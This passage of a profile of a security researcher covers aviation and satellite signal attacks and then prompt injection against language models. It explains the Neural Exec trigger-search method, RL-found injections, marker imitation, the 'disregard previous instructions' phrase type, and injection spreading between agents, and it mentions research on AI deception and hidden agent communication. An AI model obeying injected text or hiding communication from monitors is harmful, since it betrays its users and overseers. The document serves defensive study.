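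The intruder reported almost the same altitude throughout. Its measured distances did not match any single fixed point, so either it was moving along with each airliner in turn or a stationary transmitter was faking the distance. The researchers think a transmitter is more likely, since somebody should have seen an aircraft that close in good visibility. They reproduced a possible method in a shielded enclosure, using an older type of transponder reply, and it shortened the apparent distance by about 1.9 km.

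In April 2025, two members of the U.S. House of Representatives gave a different account of who was responsible. They wrote that the FAA had traced the alerts to a Secret Service counter-drone system, which the service had operated outside agreed limits. The Secret Service denied involvement, according to FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*.

Longo and colleagues go too far in calling the incident compelling evidence of a cyberattack, because the data do not show intent and a badly operated counter-drone system could be to blame. If either explanation is right, a transmitter on the ground caused airliners to receive false instructions during landing. CISA's suggestion that this is mainly a laboratory problem would then look too optimistic, even though the method used near Washington was probably not the one in the 2024 paper.

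### Listening to ships by satellite

Attacking TCAS requires transmitting a signal, which others can detect, but eavesdropping on a satellite leaves no such trace. A geostationary satellite stays above the same spot on the equator, at an altitude of about 35,800 km. Even a beam one degree wide spreads to more than 600 km across by the time it reaches the ground, and operators use much wider beams to cover oceans. Anyone inside the beam can receive the signal, whichever ship it is meant for.

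Many ships connect to the internet by satellite through a very small aperture terminal (VSAT), a small dish with a modem. James Pavur, then a doctoral student at Oxford, led a study of these connections with Daniel Moser, Strohmeier, Lenders and Martinovic. *A Tale of Sea and Sky* (2020) showed that less than $400 of ordinary satellite television equipment was enough to intercept the traffic. The team recorded more than 1.3 terabytes from four major maritime services, whose signals covered over 26 million km², about two and a half times the area of Europe.

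Cheap equipment misses parts of the signal, so the researchers wrote software to reconstruct internet traffic from damaged recordings. Much of the traffic was unencrypted. They found navigation chart data, passwords, and personal details of crew and passengers. Under some network configurations, an attacker could also take over a connection between ship and shore.

An eavesdropper usually receives only the half of a conversation that travels down to the ship, and websites that encrypt their pages still protect the content, but the exposed half was still plainly sensitive. A later American study suggests that the problem extended beyond ships and persisted. SAE International's *Glaring Vulnerabilities Discovered in Satellite Communications* (2026) reports that researchers in San Diego, using $800 of equipment, found that close to half of the satellite communications they could intercept were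 unencrypted. These included phone calls, text messages and military information.

### Why encryption slows the connection and how QPEP helps

The obvious defence is a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel that hides all traffic between two points, but it can make browsing over a geostationary satellite very slow. The satellite is so far away that a message and its answer together take 600 milliseconds or more, according to *Performance of QUIC Implementations Over Geostationary Satellite Links* (2022).

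Most internet connections use the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP). The sending computer starts with a small amount of data and waits for confirmation before it sends more. The amount can double with each round trip. If the computer starts with ten packets, which is typical, a one-megabyte file takes about seven round trips. On a cable connection with a 20-millisecond round trip, this takes a seventh of a second. By satellite it takes more than four seconds, not counting the time to set up the connection.

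Satellite companies get around this with performance-enhancing proxies, machines at either end of the satellite link that confirm receipt on behalf of the distant computer. The sender then speeds up without waiting for the real confirmation. To do this, a proxy has to read TCP's control information. According to *Exploring Proxying QUIC and HTTP/3 for Satellite Communication* (2022), it can still read this when a website encrypts only the content. A VPN encrypts the control information as well, so the proxy can no longer help, and customers appeared to have to choose between privacy and speed.

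In *QPEP* (2021), Pavur, Strohmeier, Lenders and Martinovic proposed a way to have both speed and encryption. The customer runs one program beside the satellite modem and another on a server on the ground. The first program immediately confirms receipt of data to the customer's computer, as a proxy would, and only then encrypts the data and sends it over the satellite link. It uses QUIC, a newer protocol with built-in encryption, and the program at the other end passes the data on over an ordinary TCP connection. Because the customer controls both ends, the satellite company does not have to cooperate.

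In simulations of a satellite link, web pages loaded up to 72% faster with QPEP than through a traditional VPN, and up to 54% faster than with the unencrypted proxies that many satellite companies use. These are best cases, so customers may see smaller gains. The results still undermine the argument that satellite users must give up encryption to get an acceptable speed. But the tunnel ends at the ground server, and beyond that point the traffic has only whatever protection it had originally.

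### Recognising old satellites by their signals

Engineers often cannot add cryptography to satellites that were launched without it, so a ground station may have no way to distinguish a satellite's genuine messages from forgeries that an attacker transmits nearby.

Radio fingerprinting tells transmitters apart by the slight distortions that small variations in their components cause in the signal. Joshua Smailes of Oxford led *Watch This Space* (2023), in which he, Strohmeier and colleagues applied this technique to Iridium, a network of low-orbit satellites for phone calls and data. They recorded more than a million messages and examined only the opening of each, which has a standard form, so differences there come mainly from the transmitter and the signal's path rather than the message's content.

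A neural network reduced each recording to a short list of numbers. The researchers trained it to produce similar lists for messages from the same satellite and different lists for different satellites. To check a new message, a ground station compares its list with those of known genuine messages. Adding another satellite requires some examples of its signal but no retraining. The system records 25 million samples per second, so an attacker needs expensive equipment to reproduce the fine detail.

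When the researchers replayed recorded messages with a programmable radio, the system had an equal error rate of 12%, meaning it could be set to accept 12% of the replayed messages and reject 12% of the genuine ones. A single message is therefore weak evidence, and checking several together should help, though the gain may be limited because the same attacking radio may fool the system in the same way each time. Smailes and colleagues developed the method further in *SatIQ* (2025), focusing on keeping fingerprints usable over time and adding new satellites.

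Attackers can also do better than a simple replay. In *SATversary* (2025), Smailes, Köhler and colleagues, including Strohmeier, designed attacks specifically to defeat SatIQ. They optimised jamming signals to disrupt the fingerprint, planted misleading examples in the system's data, and shaped forged messages to pass as genuine. They ran real-world tests and also used equipment that reproduces how a signal changes on its way from a satellite.

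The work also produced a defence, because a model trained to improve forged messages could detect forgeries and replays, even from a transmitter that was new to it. An attacker could try to train against that detector, so where a satellite can support cryptography, fingerprinting is better used as an additional check than as a replacement.

### Communication modules in small satellites

Newer satellites are not necessarily safer. Builders of small satellites increasingly buy ready-made parts, including the communication module that receives commands from the ground. Ulysse Planta of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany led a study of these modules, *SatBleed* (2026), for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Fischer (2026), a co-author, lists Strohmeier third among the study's five authors in *Paper on satellite security at S&P 2026*.

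The module has to be reachable by radio at all times, and the rest of the satellite trusts the commands it passes on. The researchers classified the possible attacks on it and then analysed representative products from several manufacturers. They found severe vulnerabilities, including in the modules' built-in software and communication protocols. Fingerprinting satellite signals at a ground station would not stop an attacker from exploiting these, because the hostile commands travel up to the satellite. Since different operators buy the same modules, a flaw in one product can expose many unrelated missions.

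## Prompt injection and the security of AI agents

SATversary, the 2025 attack on satellite fingerprinting, belongs to adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs designed to make machine-learning models err and of defences against them. Strohmeier had been publishing in this field with Oxford colleagues since 2020, first on image recognition and network defence. By 2024 he was also working on language models.

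In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) projected a calculated pattern of light onto a stop sign. In dim surroundings, image recognition software of the kind a self-driving car might use missed the sign in over 99% of camera frames. Retraining the software against such patterns cut the attack's success by up to 80%, but made the software somewhat less accurate under ordinary conditions.

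In *Fixed Points in Cyber Space* (2021), Schroeder de Witt, Huang and colleagues studied software that learns to recognise malicious network traffic, using the conditions of Locked Shields, a large European cyber defence exercise. They argued that attackers can disguise their traffic almost at will, and that automated defenders may end up blocking all traffic except a few narrow patterns.

Strohmeier co-wrote both papers and was first author of neither.

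### How prompt injection works

In those two cases the attacker alters pixels or traffic statistics. A language model takes in text, and text can contain instructions.

Suppose a company uses a language model to screen job applications. The developer writes an instruction asking the model to assess whether a CV meets the requirements. For each candidate, the software adds the text of the CV to that instruction and sends both to the model as one input, called a prompt. A candidate who hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve the application may get approved. This attack, called prompt injection, requires no access to the company's systems, only control over some text that the model will read.

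The example comes from David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, where he is a technical director. SQL injection is an older attack on websites. Databases take commands in a language called SQL, and careless websites used to paste whatever a visitor typed into a command, so a visitor could type a command of their own. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text.

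A language model has no equivalent. It processes a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Developers can label some of the text as data and train the model to prioritize the real instructions, but these measures only make the model less likely to follow the wrong text.

A digital signature would at least expose a forged aircraft broadcast, but it would not help the recruiter, because the CV really comes from the candidate and the hidden sentence is part of it.

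The harm an injection can do depends on what the model is connected to. A model that only summarises web pages can produce a false summary, while an agent, meaning a model that can use tools such as email or a payment system, can act on the attacker's instruction. David C advises developers to assume that an attacker could do anything that direct access to those tools would allow.

### Neural Exec

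Early prompt injections relied on phrases that people wrote by hand, usually an instruction to disregard the model's previous instructions. In the 2024 paper *Neural Exec*, Dario Pasquini (then at EPFL), Strohmeier and Carmela Troncoso instead treated finding an effective phrase as an optimisation problem, which a computer can solve by searching. The name refers to exec, an operating system call that replaces the running program with another.

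The researchers separated the attacker's instruction from the trigger, their term for the surrounding text that gets the model to carry out the instruction. They scored each trigger by the probability that the model, given the whole manipulated prompt, would produce the answer it gives when it receives the attacker's instruction alone. The program changed the trigger step by step to raise this score, averaged over many tasks and instructions so that the finished trigger would also work with instructions not used in the search.

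They tested the method on four openly available models: Llama 3 8B from Meta, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B from Mistral AI, and OpenChat 3.5. For each model, they used 100 new combinations of a legitimate task and an attacker's instruction. Another language model judged the outputs, counting an attack as successful if the output validly carried out the attacker's instruction, even if it also completed the legitimate task.

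The triggers succeeded 91% of the time on average. On every model they were at least twice as effective as the best of 12 handwritten phrases. The gap was widest on OpenChat 3.5, which had resisted the handwritten phrases unusually well. A model's resistance to known phrases is therefore weak evidence that it will resist triggers found by a search.

The 91% success rate applies only once the injected text has reached the model. Many applications first split documents into passages and give the model only those most relevant to the user's question. In a separate test of this step, the full injected text got through about 80% of the time at a common setting. If the two rates are independent, an attack on such an application would succeed roughly 73% of the time.

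The search requires a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because the program uses them to calculate which changes are promising. Anyone can download the weights of open models, but companies such as OpenAI keep theirs private. The researchers partly got around this by studying what the computer-generated triggers had in common and writing a new phrase by hand on the same principles. On the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT, this phrase worked about five times as often as earlier phrases.

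The most important finding for defenders is that the triggers varied widely. Two searches on the same model with the same settings produced triggers that shared only 5% of their tokens, so a filter that blocks a list of known phrases will miss new ones. Many triggers also imitated the special markers that separate a developer's instructions from other text, although the researchers had barred the search from using the exact markers. Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso recommended that applications remove near-copies of these markers as well as the real ones. Better still, model developers could encode the real markers in a way that ordinary text cannot reproduce. Fragments of code in ordinary prose are another warning sign, but they are no help when the document is about code.

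### Later attacks

The four models are now old and small, but Pasquini later applied the same idea to the language model built into Apple's devices. RSAC's *Rotten Apples* reports that the attack worked in 76 of 100 tests before Apple released protections in March 2026. Apple had learned of the attack in October 2025.

Attackers also no longer need a copy of the model's weights. *Learning to Inject*, which Chen, Zhang and Tramer presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, describes a system that finds injections by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The system only needs to send text to the target and observe the result.

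Attacks on agents are hard to automate in this way because an attempt succeeds only if the agent uses a particular tool with the correct details, and a near miss counts as a complete failure. Random attempts almost never succeed, so a program that learns only from successes has nothing to learn from. Chen and colleagues addressed this by training a second component to compare each attempt with the best one so far, which gives the program graded feedback even when every attempt has failed.

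Across commercial models on AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for attacks on agents, the system beat handwritten templates and several automated methods, including the search technique that Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso had adapted for Neural Exec. It also defeated Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, against which the templates failed completely. Testing a defence only with handwritten phrases, as was normal before 2024, can thus make it look far stronger than it is.

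### Whether the flaw can be fixed

David C thinks developers may never fully fix prompt injection the way they fixed the attack on databases. He compares the language model to a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable", so he thinks it is sensible to limit what it can do when an attacker succeeds.

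He endorses a rule from an online discussion between two developers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An agent reading email from strangers should be unable to do anything that the company would not let a stranger do. Ordinary software has to enforce this limit, because malicious text could get the model to ignore it. He also recommends logging what the agent does, since attackers usually need several attempts and the failed ones can reveal them. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, he suggests not using a language model for the job.

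Simon Willison (2025) rejects the argument, made by some developers, that no security measure is perfect and that a filter which stops 99% of attacks is still worth having. The remedy for the database attack works every time when programmers apply it correctly, and he argues that no online service that relies on a database would be safe if it worked only 99% of the time.

Some arithmetic supports him. An attacker who gets through 1% of the time and can make 100 independent attempts has a chance of

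1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

of succeeding at least once. But the calculation assumes that nobody notices the 99 failures, and it leaves out how much damage one success does. A 99% filter is useful in front of an agent with few privileges and good monitoring. In front of an agent that can move money unsupervised, it is nowhere near enough.

The pessimism rests on how current language models handle text. A different design might separate instructions from data, but nobody has yet shown one that does so reliably while keeping the flexibility that makes these models useful.

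### The 2023 workshop on multi-agent security

Companies increasingly connect several agents so that one passes its results to the next. Strohmeier took part in an early attempt to make the security of such systems a research field. He was one of six organisers of the workshop "Multi-Agent Security: Security as Key to AI Safety", held at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in New Orleans on 16 December 2023. Another organiser was Christian Schroeder de Witt, the lead author of the paper on network defence.

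The workshop's organisers, who abbreviated the field as MASEC, wrote that researchers in cyber security, AI development, AI safety and policy had few places to exchange knowledge. The workshop was meant to bring them together and to begin a "blueprint" of the security problems that arise when many AI systems interact. The call for papers, MASEC's *Submissions* (2023), invited technical work, benchmarks and opinion pieces of up to four pages. Suggested topics included poisoned training data, AI systems that deceive people, collusion in online markets, methods of verifying what an agent will do, and how attackers and defenders evolve in response to each other, which was the subject of the 2021 paper. The organisers also asked whether purely defensive capabilities are possible.

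They defined the field very broadly. A "multi-agent system" could include people and institutions as well as software, and "security" included an individual's freedom from threats and coercion. This breadth suited a first meeting of separate communities, but it leaves little outside the field.

Two invited speakers gave reasons for looking beyond single models. Hammond (2023) argued in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that systems of many advanced agents were coming soon and would bring different kinds of risk from a single agent. In *Multi-Agent Vulnerabilities in Superhuman AI*, Adam Gleave described programs that play the board game Go better than any human but lose to a simple strategy designed to exploit them. Go should be a favourable case, because playing it well is almost the same as being hard to exploit. If even these programs can be exploited, a model that does well in ordinary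 tests may also fail against an opponent looking for its weaknesses.

Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) later made the fullest version of the argument in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*. Schroeder de Witt led the group, which did not include Strohmeier. They trace the field to the 2023 workshop, and their central claim is that "individually safe agents can compose into unsafe systems". Each agent may know things the others do not, a harmful instruction can spread from one to the next, and agents can affect one another through shared files or websites without exchanging a message. Testing each agent separately would miss all of this. Reading every message might not be enough either, because harmful coordination can look like normal conversation. Strohmeier also co-authored a 2024 NeurIPS paper on hidden communication between AI agents, which *The Helpful Agent Problem*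 (2026) cites.

Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues acknowledge that they are trying to anticipate threats that are not yet common, so much of their case is a forecast. The spread of injected instructions between agents is easier to test, and researchers have begun to measure it.

### Controls between agents

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, an ICML workshop paper, Paul and Nandy (2026) built a system of six agents that analyses financial documents. One agent, the orchestrator, assigns tasks to the others, including one that checks compliance with regulations. If a document causes the compliance agent to wrongly approve something, the orchestrator accepts the approval as valid and passes it on. A filter on the system's inputs would not catch the harmful message, because it comes from inside the system.

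Paul and Nandy tried 14 kinds of attack, with 50 different texts for each. They then added four controls. Agents signed their messages, and software checked and cleaned the text passing between agents. Each agent could use only the tools its role required, and a monitor looked for unusual patterns of communication.

| Where the attack enters | Success with written rules only | With the best single control | With all four |
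|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | 19% | 8.4% (cleaning text) | 3.8% |
| Documents and other tool output | 43% | 9.5% (cleaning text) | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 2.8% (signatures) | 1.2% |
| Orchestrator's decisions | 28% | 4.5% (monitoring) | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report an overall fall from 31.2% to 4.2%, although their figures for the separate kinds of attack average about 3.2%. The improvement is large either way, and the controls added only about 5% to the running time. No single control worked well everywhere, which supports using them together.

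The result for signatures is puzzling, because a signature proves which agent sent a message, but an agent misled by an attacker will still sign its own messages. Limiting each agent's tools is better justified, because it works even when the agent is completely fooled, and it is close to what David C recommends.

Two things limit how far the numbers apply today. The tests used three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and the published rates are the highest among the three. The attackers also used a fixed set of texts that they could not adjust to the new controls. Paul and Nandy cite a review in which attackers who did adapt beat leading defences more than 85% of the time, and Chen and colleagues' success against a specially trained model supports this finding. The 4.2% is best read as the success rate of an attacker who doesn't know what defences are in place.

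### Strohmeier's public position

English-language searches found no talk, interview or essay in which Strohmeier gives his own view of the risks of AI. The searches did not cover Swiss media in German, so there may be one. Six organisers jointly made the workshop's claim that security is the key to AI safety, and three authors wrote the recommendations in *Neural Exec*.

His employer, the Cyber-Defence Campus, has taken up the subject more visibly. Julian Martin (2026), in *Cyber-Defence Campus Conference 2026*, announced "AI at the Frontlines" as the theme of the Campus's June conference. The Campus's research review in March included work on how AI can help both cyberattackers and defenders, but Strohmeier's talk that day was about satellites.
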